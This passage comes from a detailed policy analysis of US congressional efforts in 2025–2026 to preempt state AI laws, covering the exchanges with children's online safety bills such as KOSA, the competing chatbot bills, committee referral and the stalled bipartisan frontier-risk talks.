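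Bullock also argues for federal action on the ground that states lack the capacity to run a demanding system. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules, so auditors could end up competing to be the least troublesome. California's law has a similar limit, since xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could comply with a framework that described its safety practices only in general terms. The Commerce Department could set higher standards, but it could also do so if federal law were only a floor. The argument therefore supports strong federal duties but doesn't by itself justify displacing state ones.

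States can point to their record, since GAAIA's drafters took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53, which was already in force while Congress was circulating drafts. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that state lawmakers feared losing the power to address AI's worst effects. Their concern is reasonable, because a state legislature can respond to a local harm within months, and a mistake in one state's law affects fewer people than a mistake in federal law. The second advantage is weaker for frontier models, since a bad rule in California can affect a model's users everywhere.

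When Congress has preempted state laws, it has typically replaced them with a substantive federal rule, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) article on the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, proposed a similar test when GAAIA came out, telling Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". GAAIA fails that test on AB 2013, because small developers would no longer have had to disclose their training data under either state or federal law. Trahan's office considered this a benefit, since it would have spared startups and open-source developers the paperwork. That may be good policy, but it has little to do with catastrophic risk, and a separate bill would let Congress vote on it directly.

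## Exchanging limits on state law for other federal AI bills

The FRONTIER Act would exchange state power over frontier models for federal duties on the same subject. Since mid-2025, the White House and several Republican senators have tried a looser exchange, in which members of Congress accept limits on state AI laws in return for action on other bills, mainly on children's safety online. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has been central to most of these talks. She negotiated one deal, abandoned it a day later, and spent much of 2026 working on another.

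### How a bargain joins separate bills

Political scientists call this kind of vote trading logrolling. Negotiators usually put both sides' provisions in one bill, so that members have to accept or reject them together. They can also keep the bills separate and link them with promises. A committee chair might schedule a markup for one bill if its sponsor stops blocking another, or the president might promise to support a bill if Congress also passes a second one.

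Separate bills are easier to draft, but one side usually has to make its concession first. Suppose Congress bars states from enforcing AI laws in June, on the understanding that it will pass a children's safety bill in September. By September the supporters of the June law have what they wanted, and House leaders can let the children's bill die. Its supporters can't easily undo the June law, because a repeal would need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

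Drafters can shift that risk with a sentence such as "Section 3 takes effect on the date of enactment of the Kids Online Safety Act." The limit on state law would take effect only if the children's bill became law. But the sentence would have to specify what that bill must contain, because the two chambers disagree about it. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require platforms to take reasonable steps to protect minors from features such as endless scrolling. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that the House version has no such duty of care.

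### Counting to 60

The Senate of the 119th Congress has 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, counting two independents who sit with the Democrats. If every Republican supports a bill, it needs seven Democrats to reach 60 votes. It needs another Democrat for each Republican who doesn't support it. The count below uses invented numbers to show how easily one provision can change the result.

| Version of the bill | Republicans | Democrats | Total |
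|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on state AI laws alone | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| The same limits plus KOSA | 47 | 15 | 62 |
| KOSA plus wider limits that also cover state child-safety laws | 46 | 7 | 53 |

Adding KOSA brings in four Republicans who want federal protections for children before states lose theirs, but drives away three who fear censorship. Twelve Democrats join and one leaves, so the net gain across both parties is 12 votes. Negotiators then rewrite one clause to widen the limits on state law and please technology companies. Two Republicans who dislike state rules on social media come back, but three others and eight Democrats leave, for a net loss of nine votes.

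In 2024, the Senate passed a package containing KOSA by 91 to 3, according to Duball's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (2026). *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that Blackburn told colleagues in August 2026 that 75 senators backed the bill. At least 22 of them must be Democrats, since there are only 53 Republicans. But a senator who supports KOSA doesn't necessarily support KOSA with limits on state law attached. If 16 of the 75 refused those limits and nobody else joined, the combined bill would have 59 votes and fail.

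These numbers also suggest that KOSA's sponsors have enough votes in the Senate. They still need the House, which did not pass the 2024 package, and a president willing to press House Republicans. Supporters of preemption have the White House on their side but lack Senate votes, so on paper each side has something the other needs.

### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI, as part of the budget bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The ban included no federal safety duties to replace the state ones.

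Senate Republicans, led by Cruz, turned the ban into a condition on broadband money. Their text offered $500 million through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) and required states that took the money to stop enforcing their AI laws. An even split would give each state $10 million, which a large state could afford to refuse. In a press release on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, Cantwell argued that states wouldn't really have this choice, because the Commerce Secretary could withhold a state's other BEAD funds until it accepted the new ones. This is an opponent's reading, but some Republicans also objected to the ban. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) quoted Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Cruz's state, who called it "federal overreach".

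Budget procedure let the Senate pass the bill by a simple majority, so Cruz didn't need 60 votes. But if all 47 Democrats voted to remove the moratorium, they would need only four Republicans for a majority. Blackburn was planning an amendment to remove it, so Cruz had a strong reason to make a deal with her.

Blackburn and Cruz reached a deal on 29 June. Axios reported that the deal cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness. Blackburn said she looked forward to working with Cruz "in the coming months" on passing KOSA and a privacy law. So she would have given up her amendment immediately in return for the exemptions and the hope of later help.

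The deal's weak point was the wording of its exemptions. They covered "generally applicable" laws, such as those on child online safety or the protection of a person's voice, but only if they could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Blackburn particularly wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of musicians' voices. Nearly all of that law's burden falls on AI companies, so a court could easily find that burden disproportionate.

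LawAI, Bullock's institute, concluded that the new text would most likely fail to protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save. Its reasons included a comma that made the burden test appear to apply to every law on the list, not just the last. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collected this analysis with about two dozen other objections. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, opposed the new text. The AFL-CIO, a union federation, thought it worse than the original in one respect, because it could also block ordinary common-law claims. Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, two of Trump's allies outside government, complained of a "semi-truck sized" loophole. Although Cantwell's staff chose the quotes, groups that rarely agree had found the same flaw within a day.

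Blackburn withdrew from the deal on the evening of 30 June. She said that Congress couldn't block state laws until it had passed "legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework", according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. A day earlier she had been willing to let those bills follow the moratorium. On the morning of 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, describes the result as a defeat for Cruz.

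The margin of the moratorium's defeat is a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Once the deal collapsed, its supporters had no reason to defend an unpopular provision that was going to lose anyway. They also had little public support from the president. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) noted that Trump never said anything specific about the moratorium, although his Commerce Secretary supported it.

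The collapse is better evidence about drafting. Blackburn accepted the idea of exempting some state laws but changed her mind after critics checked the exemption against actual laws. A clause naming the ELVIS Act might have kept her support, though the broadband condition would still have put off others. The collapse doesn't show whether senators would exchange preemption for KOSA, because the budget bill didn't contain KOSA.

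The compromise also exempted only the subjects that Blackburn cared about, which did not include catastrophic risk. Under it, California would have had to choose between taking the money and enforcing SB 53, which it enacted that September.

### The White House's terms

In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Secretary to list the most "onerous" ones within 90 days. States with laws on the list would lose access to BEAD money not used for building networks, as far as federal law allowed. This revived, by executive order, the broadband condition that had failed in the Senate.

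The order also asked two White House advisers to draft a legislative recommendation and barred them from proposing to preempt three kinds of state law: child safety protections, most rules on data centers, and rules on a state's own use of AI. These exemptions limit only what the advisers could recommend to Congress. They don't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Secretary from listing one, so Lennett overstates the child safety exemption by calling it a carve-out that preserves such laws.

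The administration's conduct supports the narrower reading. In February 2026 it wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate to oppose a bill that would have made AI developers publish plans for public safety and child protection. More than 50 Republican state lawmakers then wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about federal interference. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, had already led a group against the 2025 moratorium, so some Republican state officials had now objected to preemption through executive pressure as well as through statute.

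The recommendation that followed, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was published on 20 March. It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while leaving states free to enforce generally applicable laws, including "particular laws to protect children". This wording raises the same problem that ended the Blackburn-Cruz deal. A state ban on child sexual abuse material would clearly survive because it applies to everyone, but a law requiring chatbots to respond safely to a suicidal teenager might not, because it applies only to AI. A state could cite the word "particular" to argue for keeping the chatbot law, but that is less certain protection than the December order's promise to spare child-safety laws whether or not they were generally applicable.

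On catastrophic risk, the framework would remove more state regulation than it would add at the federal level. It would bar states from regulating AI development at all, displacing the central duties of SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois. In exchange, it includes a request that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, but no safety duties for frontier developers. It also opposes any "new federal rulemaking body" for AI, an objection that the White House could raise against the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary.

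### Blackburn's broad bill

Sen. Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act two days before the White House published its framework. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from her office, groups the draft's contents around children, creators, conservatives and communities. The draft includes KOSA and the NO FAKES Act, which would make people and companies liable for distributing digital copies of someone's voice or likeness without consent. The draft would also require audits of AI systems for political bias and quarterly reports on AI-related layoffs.

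The catastrophic-risk part is an Energy Department program to test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control. It closely resembles the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act. The draft would also give CAISI a legal basis. Joining someone else's package appeals to a sponsor of frontier legislation because a testing program that has stalled as a separate bill could pass with the support for children's safety and musicians' rights.

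In *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), Blackburn's office listed the AI safety groups ARI, Encode AI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network as supporters, alongside record companies, Hollywood studios and bereaved parents. ARI had opposed the Blackburn-Cruz compromise nine months earlier. Its president, Carson, now praised a "rulebook that puts people first", although he soon attacked GAAIA for displacing state law. The quotes don't establish that these groups had accepted the exchange. Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, called only certain provisions a strong starting point for negotiation, and the office's summary of the draft doesn't describe its preemption clause.

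The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* attacked the breadth that had brought these supporters together. It agreed that Congress should put CAISI on a firm footing, but pointed out that a narrower bill from Senators Todd Young and Cantwell would do so "without the extra baggage". It also called it strange that the draft created a second evaluation program at the Energy Department, with a 90-day deadline and no new money.

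Some provisions of Blackburn's draft conflicted with the White House's framework. The draft declares that training AI on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use, while the White House asked Congress to leave that question to the courts. The draft also lets private parties sue developers over defective AI systems, while the White House warned against "open-ended liability". Blackburn's office said the draft, which names the president in its title, would accomplish his goals, but on copyright it would have done the opposite.

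### The offer of June 2026

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by the summer, states were regulating AI more despite the president's warnings. On 8 June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was negotiating a smaller package with Blackburn. Congress would preempt some state AI laws, and the White House would support the NO FAKES Act, age verification and the Senate's version of KOSA. Blackburn's spokesperson said the package would not be a "blanket pre-emption" of laws on AI or child safety.

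A spokesperson described those terms while the text was still under negotiation, and other accounts soon differed. Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, reported that White House staff had presented five points to child-safety advocates. According to people familiar with the meeting, the points included preempting all state social media protections, such as parental consent rules, as well as state laws protecting minors from chatbots. A White House official told Mitchell that the administration had no position on the proposals. By then, the treatment of state child-safety laws had changed repeatedly.

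| Proposal | State child-safety laws it would spare |
|---|---|
| Blackburn-Cruz amendment, June 2025 | Generally applicable ones that don't burden AI too much |
| Executive order, December 2025 | All lawful ones, but only in the recommendation to Congress |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Generally applicable ones, and arguably some written for AI |
| Points reported by Mitchell, June 2026 | Few; laws on social media and chatbots would go |

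Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that had backed Blackburn's March draft, told Mitchell that preemption should extend only as far as the federal protections that replace the state ones, a test much like the one Steinhauser had proposed for GAAIA. KOSA with preemption of state laws on the same platform duties would pass this test. The five points would fail it, because they would remove state chatbot protections and the reported package had nothing specifically on chatbots to replace them. Child-safety groups were still asking for federal chatbot protections through the GUARD Act.

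Industry was divided too. Meta reportedly dropped its opposition to the package because of the preemption and because another provision, the App Store Accountability Act, could move some responsibility for children's safety from Meta to Apple and Google. A provision that wins over one company can therefore give others a reason to object. It can also alarm supporters of the children's bills. One advocate for KOSA told Mitchell that a version Meta could accept was probably not worth having. A technology lobbyist quoted in *White House's new push to block state AI* (2026) was surprised by the offer, given industry's concerns about the children's bills and their weak support in the House.

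Free-speech and free-market groups objected to what the White House would concede in exchange for preemption. FIRE, a free-speech group, argued that KOSA would let federal officials press platforms to censor lawful speech, and said this risk had stalled the bill in the House. The R Street Institute, a free-market group, objected to both KOSA's duty of care and age checks in app stores. The James Madison Institute, another free-market group, wanted relief from state AI laws but thought that preemption on these terms would be a "Pyrrhic victory". Objections like these are why three Republicans left in the hypothetical count. The ACLU had opposed the 2025 moratorium and also opposes KOSA, so combining the two gave it more to oppose.

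AI safety groups had the least to gain. The terms Axios reported included nothing on the Energy Department's testing program or any other catastrophic-risk measure. Axios also concluded that the talks made GAAIA an unlikely vehicle for AI policy in this Congress. If Congress gave technology companies broad preemption in return for KOSA, sponsors of a frontier bill would have little left to offer those companies. If preemption covered only the subjects of the children's bills, those sponsors could still offer broader preemption, so safety groups had a stake in the preemption clause.

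The deal was still unsettled in late July. Duball reported that Trump, Cruz and Blackburn discussed the package at the White House on 20 July, but that Trump gave no final endorsement. Reports first said that Cruz doubted the package's chances, then that he backed it. The House had meanwhile passed its own children's package, the KIDS Act. In their *Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), Blackburn and Blumenthal, who wrote KOSA, called it a "pale imitation" of accountability. In August the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote as a separate bill.

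That vote showed that KOSA's supporters could make progress in the Senate without conceding anything on state law, so they had less reason to accept a wide preemption clause. They still had no way to get the bill through the House. A president's endorsement might have helped there, but Trump didn't give one, so this episode doesn't show whether it would have. By September, senators were discussing a different exchange. The draft from Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar that Stan described would override state AI laws in return for federal duties on catastrophic risk, which is much closer to the bargain in the FRONTIER Act.

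### The House privacy bill and the Democrats' terms

House Republicans released a national privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, on 22 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* (2026) reported that it would let consumers see, correct and delete their personal data, and would replace the state laws that already give many of them such rights. The bill passes the first part of Cochrane's test because it replaces state privacy rules with federal rules on the same subject. Technology and retail groups, which had wanted one national standard for years, welcomed the bill.

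It still failed to attract Democrats. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, complained that Republicans had written it without Democratic input. Democrats favored a federal floor and wanted people to be able to sue companies themselves, while the bill left enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. By 21 July it was stuck in committee with no timetable. Even when limits on state law are exchanged for a federal law on the same subject, the parties can evidently still disagree about whether the federal law is strong enough. California had the most to lose because its state law is the most comprehensive. The bill's failure also left half of Blackburn's 2025 condition unmet, because the package she negotiated in June 2026 had no general privacy law.

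House Democrats sought to protect state AI laws rather than win more concessions in exchange for preempting them. On the Friday in March when the White House published its framework, they introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, which Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* described as an effort to ensure that states can keep passing AI safeguards. Duball reported that they were also considering a bipartisan group on AI if they won the majority. Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, said he wanted a balanced AI law, "the sooner the better", but saw little time for it in the calendar. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, suspected that Schumer preferred to wait until after the election, when Democrats expected to have more bargaining power.

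## Choosing committees and the order in which bills move

Even if both sides accept a bargain over state law, a committee still has to take it up. On 21 July 2026, Duball counted only 33 days left in the year when both chambers were due to work. Cruz hoped to use some of the Commerce Committee's time for children's safety and some for frontier models. The committee approved the main children's safety bills in August but didn't reach the frontier model bill before the election.

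### How wording decides a bill's route

House rules list the subjects that belong to each committee, and the parliamentarian compares each new bill with those lists. Sponsors can't choose the committee, but they can influence the choice through the bill's wording. The FRONTIER Act's official title describes federal oversight of AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", and House rules give "interstate and foreign commerce generally" to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The phrase clearly points to that committee, though the sponsors may have had other reasons for using it.

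The agency a bill empowers also helps determine which committee receives it. The Kill Switch Act would amend the Homeland Security Act and let the Department of Homeland Security issue shutdown orders, which gives the House Homeland Security Committee a strong claim to the bill. If its sponsors, Lieu and Moran, had given that power to the Commerce Secretary, the Energy and Commerce Committee would have had the better claim. Criminal penalties and new rights to sue tend to bring in the judiciary committees. Sponsors can draft a bill to reach a friendlier chair, but they may end up with a less suitable regulator, and the law could remain in force long after that chair has left.

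The House referred the FRONTIER Act to Energy and Commerce, and also to Science, Space, and Technology "for a period to be subsequently determined by the Speaker", so the Science Committee has no deadline yet. If Energy and Commerce reports the bill, the Speaker can set one, and the Science Committee loses the bill when it passes. Until then, the Science chair can rewrite the committee's portion, do nothing, or ask for changes in return for waiving the committee's turn. Chairs often waive their turn, so an extra referral rarely stops a bill that party leaders want. It is a bigger obstacle when leaders don't care about the bill, because one more chair can ignore it.

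GAAIA, as a draft, had no referral, so the committees below are an inference from House rules.

| Part of GAAIA | Subject in House rules | Probable committee |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and audits | Interstate commerce | Energy and Commerce |
| CAISI and the national research resource | Federal standards agency; scientific research | Science, Space, and Technology |
| AI teaching, college centers and layoff notices | Education and labor | Education and Workforce |
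| Higher penalties for fraud; antitrust protection for sharing cyber threats | Criminal law; monopolies | Judiciary |
| Renewal of the cyber information-sharing law | Homeland security | Homeland Security |
| Coalitions with friendly governments | Foreign relations | Foreign Affairs |

Six committees is a plausible number, since the American Action Forum counted seven for the American Leadership in AI Act. But the lists in the rules don't always determine which committees receive a bill. The House didn't refer the FRONTIER Act to Judiciary, even though it includes prison terms of up to ten years. GAAIA's fraud section would have been harder to treat as incidental, because it changed general criminal law instead of punishing violations of the bill itself.

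The more committees a bill is referred to, the less likely it is to clear all of them in time. If each committee had an 80% chance of finishing in time, independently of the others, a bill with two referrals would clear both 64% of the time, and a bill with six would clear all of them 26% of the time. Real committees aren't independent, because a determined Speaker can hurry all of them. The calculation is therefore most useful for a bill the Speaker isn't pushing, and Speaker Johnson had shown no interest in regulating frontier models.

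### Two committees, two chatbot bills

The Senate usually refers a bill to one committee, so sponsors avoid most of these delays. But two bills about the same product can go to different committees, and neither committee has to make its bill consistent with the other's.

This happened with children's chatbots in April 2026. The Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 for Hawley's GUARD Act, according to Roll Call's *Ban on kids’ companion chatbots advanced by Senate committee*. The bill would bar minors from companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and would create a new crime, so Judiciary was a natural place for it. Cruz introduced the CHATBOT Act the same week. His bill regulates a consumer product without banning it. It went to his own committee, Commerce, which approved it in August. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* describes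 the approach as putting parents in charge.

| Question | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company verify ages? | Yes, with government identification or another commercially reasonable method | No; its duties cover users the company otherwise knows are minors |
| Can minors use companion chatbots? | No | Yes, under a parent's supervision or with a parent's consent |
| What about suicide? | A crime to knowingly provide a chatbot that might encourage it | Reasonable efforts to prevent help with it; referral to crisis services; notice to a parent with a linked account |

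Suppose a 15-year-old wants a companion chatbot and a parent agrees. Under the CHATBOT Act, the company could open an account with the most protective settings. Under the GUARD Act, it would have to verify the teenager's age and refuse. If Congress passed both bills, the company could comply by refusing, so the parent's consent would matter only for other chatbots, such as a homework tutor. Many general chatbots can play a character or discuss a breakup, so a company would need to know whether occasional use of this kind makes a chatbot a companion.

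The GUARD Act would also make the CHATBOT Act apply to more children. A company that had to verify every user's age could no longer say it didn't know a user was 12, so it would have to offer that child a family account. Sponsors of the CHATBOT Act may like this result, but they chose not to require age checks, which NetChoice says would create collections of identity documents for criminals to steal. Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted for the GUARD Act despite concerns about privacy and security.

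The Commerce Committee has a similar problem with two of its own bills. As introduced, the CHATBOT Act let parents read a log of a child's conversations. Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would limit how long a chatbot can keep and use its memory of those conversations. At the August markup, Cruz argued that parents should be able to choose a longer period, for example so that a chatbot could keep helping a child learn a language. Cantwell thought unlimited memory was too risky. Whatever period Congress chooses, the text should specify whether a parent's log counts as memory. Otherwise, a company might have to keep a conversation under one law and delete it under the other.

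Members of Congress introduced more chatbot bills during the summer, including the CHAT Act 2.0, which covers minors who use companion chatbots, and the Senior Chatbot Protection Act (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The GUARD Act requires a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human every 30 minutes, while the House's Conversational AI Services Act allows three hours between disclosures. A company could comply with both by using the shorter interval, but Congress has no good reason to enact both.

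Someone would have to reconcile the texts before a final vote. The simplest way is a floor amendment with one definition of companion chatbots, one standard for determining age, and a rule that parental consent doesn't authorize anything the GUARD Act forbids. Cruz, Blackburn and Klobuchar sit on both committees, so they are well placed to negotiate it. If they wait until the Senate and House reconcile their bills, negotiators will also have to deal with the House's KIDS Act.

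### Why the children's bills went first

Cruz publicly made children's safety a priority well before the August markup. At a rally for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) on 12 May, he said, "If we do nothing else in Washington, we need to be protecting our kids", as The Washington Times (2026) reported. In June, he told Politico that the committee's AI markup should cover bills with "a real chance of passing into law".

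Press reports gave 29 July as the likely date for that markup, but Cruz never officially scheduled it. Blackburn's package was one source of uncertainty. NAMIC (2026), an insurance trade association, reported that Cruz said on 21 July that he intended to mark up a children's bill with narrow AI preemption if Blackburn introduced one, and that he expected to support it. NAMIC called this a change of position and warned that the markup could slip to September. Cruz then confirmed that the committee would not take up a frontier bill until after the August recess, according to the newsletter Franklin Square Tech Weekly. Negotiators still disagreed about mandatory safety testing, government oversight and what companies would have to do about risks. Postponing the markup gave them more time but used up some of the few working days left.

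The news site Legis1 called the new order "a deliberate legislative strategy" to put children's safety ahead of broader AI regulation. Cruz's words in May support that reading, but the state of the bills could also explain the order more simply. The children's bills had finished texts and support from both parties, and the frontier bill had neither, so a chair who applied Cruz's June test would have chosen the same order without deciding which subject mattered more.

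On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA, the CHATBOT Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and the Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act by voice vote. Its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists changes to all four. The toy bill, the mildest of them, orders a study of possible injuries to children, and two consumer protection agencies would recommend next steps. Regulating AI toys would still require another law or new regulations if the bill passed.

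A fifth bill, the SCREEN Act, would require pornography websites to block minors. The committee voted for it 15 to 13 along party lines but must vote again because too few senators attended in person. A majority of the committee's 28 members must be present to send a bill to the full Senate, so if all 13 Democrats stay away, all 15 Republicans have to attend. This gives the minority some power over committee time. *Cruz*, a Senate Commerce Committee press release about another session, describes how Democrats stopped a markup of nine bipartisan bills by boycotting it. Cruz complained that the Democrats had already negotiated and agreed to those bills. A contested frontier bill would be even easier to delay this way.

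Senators kept KOSA narrow so that it could advance. Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, proposed an amendment requiring social media companies to report how much mental health advertising they carry. He withdrew it after committee leaders asked for a clean bill (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). In July, parents who had lost children to online harms had likewise urged Cruz and Cantwell to take up KOSA unchanged.

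Liu also reported that David Inserra of the Cato Institute shared the free-speech concerns that FIRE had raised about KOSA. Liu recorded a separate complaint from the Leadership Conference's technology center and seven partner groups that the package did too little, because it set no enforceable rules on discrimination or AI transparency for people of every age. This complaint matters for the order of bills because anyone who wants broad consumer protection would still need other legislation, even if all the August bills become law.

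### The September talks

The frontier talks resumed after the recess with some optimism. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Cantwell had posted her concerns on X on 9 September.

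Cantwell wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and told the Senate on 15 September that her colleagues should stop letting industry do what it wants. Republicans had a majority in committee, so Cruz didn't strictly need Cantwell's vote there. But the bill would need Democratic votes on the floor, and many Democrats would probably look to their party's senior member on the committee for guidance. Leaving Cantwell out of the talks made it easier for three senators to agree on a text but harder to find votes for it.

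Thune and Klobuchar's new AI bill built on legislation that they had moved out of committee in the previous Congress, aides told Roll Call. But Thune said only that they would see whether it got "any traction". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, didn't expect a solution to be ready for a vote. Several senators said that Republicans hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day.

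The bill also had to compete for floor time with bills unrelated to AI. Semafor's *Republicans punt Trump's difficult agenda to fall* (2026) reported that Thune had set aside mid-September for bills on cryptocurrency and college sports, and possibly for a party-line spending bill. All three were difficult, and senators wanted to go home to campaign.

According to Thune, Trump's opposition was less of a barrier than it looked. He told Kight (2026) on 23 September that the threats were real and that the president was "not really dug in" against guardrails (*Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Thune had an interest in sounding hopeful, since it would have been hard to persuade other Republicans to support a bill that the president was sure to veto.

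By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that both Cruz and Klobuchar had ruled out committee action before the election. Cruz said that the two sides still had no agreement and that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck". The talks had started with a powerful committee chair, the majority leader and an experienced Democrat, about as good a starting position as a Senate bill can have, but the negotiators still had not introduced a bill.

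### The blocked request and the accord

On the same day, Warner tried to bypass the committee by asking the Senate to pass the AI Safety Board bill by unanimous consent. He said the bill was as "pared down as possible" and that every senator he had spoken to thought Congress needed to act. Schatz argued that companies heading for huge stock offerings would put the value of those offerings ahead of safety. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said the bill could be part of a wider approach.

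Cruz objected, criticizing the board's powers and the bill's failure to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He also warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner", which is a fair complaint about a request to pass a bill without a markup, but less convincing from a senator who had spent weeks negotiating another AI bill without publishing the text. The objection also kept the subject in Cruz's committee, because any senator who wanted a bill on frontier models would still have to deal with him as its chair.

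While the Senate was declining to consider Warner's bill, Trump and Johnson were having lunch at the White House with the heads of several AI and technology companies. The White House later released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that Trump and the executives had signed. According to Roll Call, the document made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, listed specific steps, and said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Johnson praised the industry's internal controls and outside reviews but did not commit to writing a bill.

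The accord probably didn't cause Cruz's objection, since he objected before the White House released the text. It could hinder or help later bills. Leaders who don't want to legislate can cite it as evidence that the companies are already acting, as Johnson did before the White House published it. But a company that has promised to take certain steps will find it harder to argue that a law requiring them is unworkable. Thom Tillis, who had suggested in September that Congress could codify some industry rules, treated the meeting as a way to start the process.

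The talks don't appear to have recovered after the election. Hashim and colleagues reported no markup of the Cruz bill when they reviewed federal AI legislation on 4 December. They also left it off their list of three serious frontier bills, which were Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and the MONITOR Act, a new licensing bill from Senator Adam Schiff. The executive branch was moving faster, and a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

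### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Cruz and Klobuchar had already been the lead Senate sponsors of one AI bill that became law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers sexual images published without consent. The Senate first passed it in December 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later. The two senators reintroduced it in January 2025, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February. The House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2 under suspension of the rules, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

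The bill's sponsors used the fastest route in each chamber, and members had little to object to. The bill dealt with one harm that voters could easily understand, relied on an existing agency, the Federal Trade Commission, to enforce its rules on platforms, and had no clause displacing state law. Melania Trump campaigned for it, which made Republican opposition awkward. Digital rights groups warned that people could abuse the 48-hour removal rule to get lawful posts taken down, but they persuaded almost nobody in Congress.

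Sponsors of a catastrophic-risk bill can copy only part of the route that worked for the TAKE IT DOWN Act. They can limit the bill to one subject and leave state law alone, but a bill that lets officials stop a company from releasing its main product gives members much more to object to. Kennedy's and Warner's requests in September each failed on a single objection, although both senators had tried to keep their bills short. That route is therefore more realistic for a small piece of a frontier bill, such as a confidential channel for reporting incidents, than for a whole system of testing and emergency orders.

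The law also provides some evidence on whether one success makes Congress lose interest. The campaign for children's safety continued after it passed, and the Judiciary and Commerce committees both approved related bills in 2026. But Congress hadn't passed another stand-alone AI law by August 2026. KOSA's sponsors kept their public support but still had the same problem in the House.

### Three possible orders

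Congress could pass a catastrophic-risk bill first, pass consumer bills first, or move both together.

| | Catastrophic risk first | Consumer bills first | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee time | Long negotiations before a markup | Short, since several bills are ready | As long as the slowest part needs |
| Leverage | Sponsors can't use popular children's provisions to win votes | Frontier sponsors lose those provisions as something to offer | Popular provisions can win votes for the rest, or fail with it |
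| Urgency | Earliest start for a system that takes time to build | Earliest help for harms already happening | Both wait |
| Pressure afterwards | Leaders may treat AI as dealt with | The same, with the larger risks still unregulated | Little unfinished business if it passes, two losses if it fails |

Warner argued on the Senate floor for dealing with catastrophic risk first, saying that if Congress gets safety wrong, it may miss its chance to address workforce, liability and national security. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups took a similar position in a letter to Senate leaders signed on 16 September. They called binding frontier standards a "necessary foundation" and said that other measures, including chatbot safety for children, also deserved attention. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies were among the signatories, so support extended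 beyond AI safety groups.

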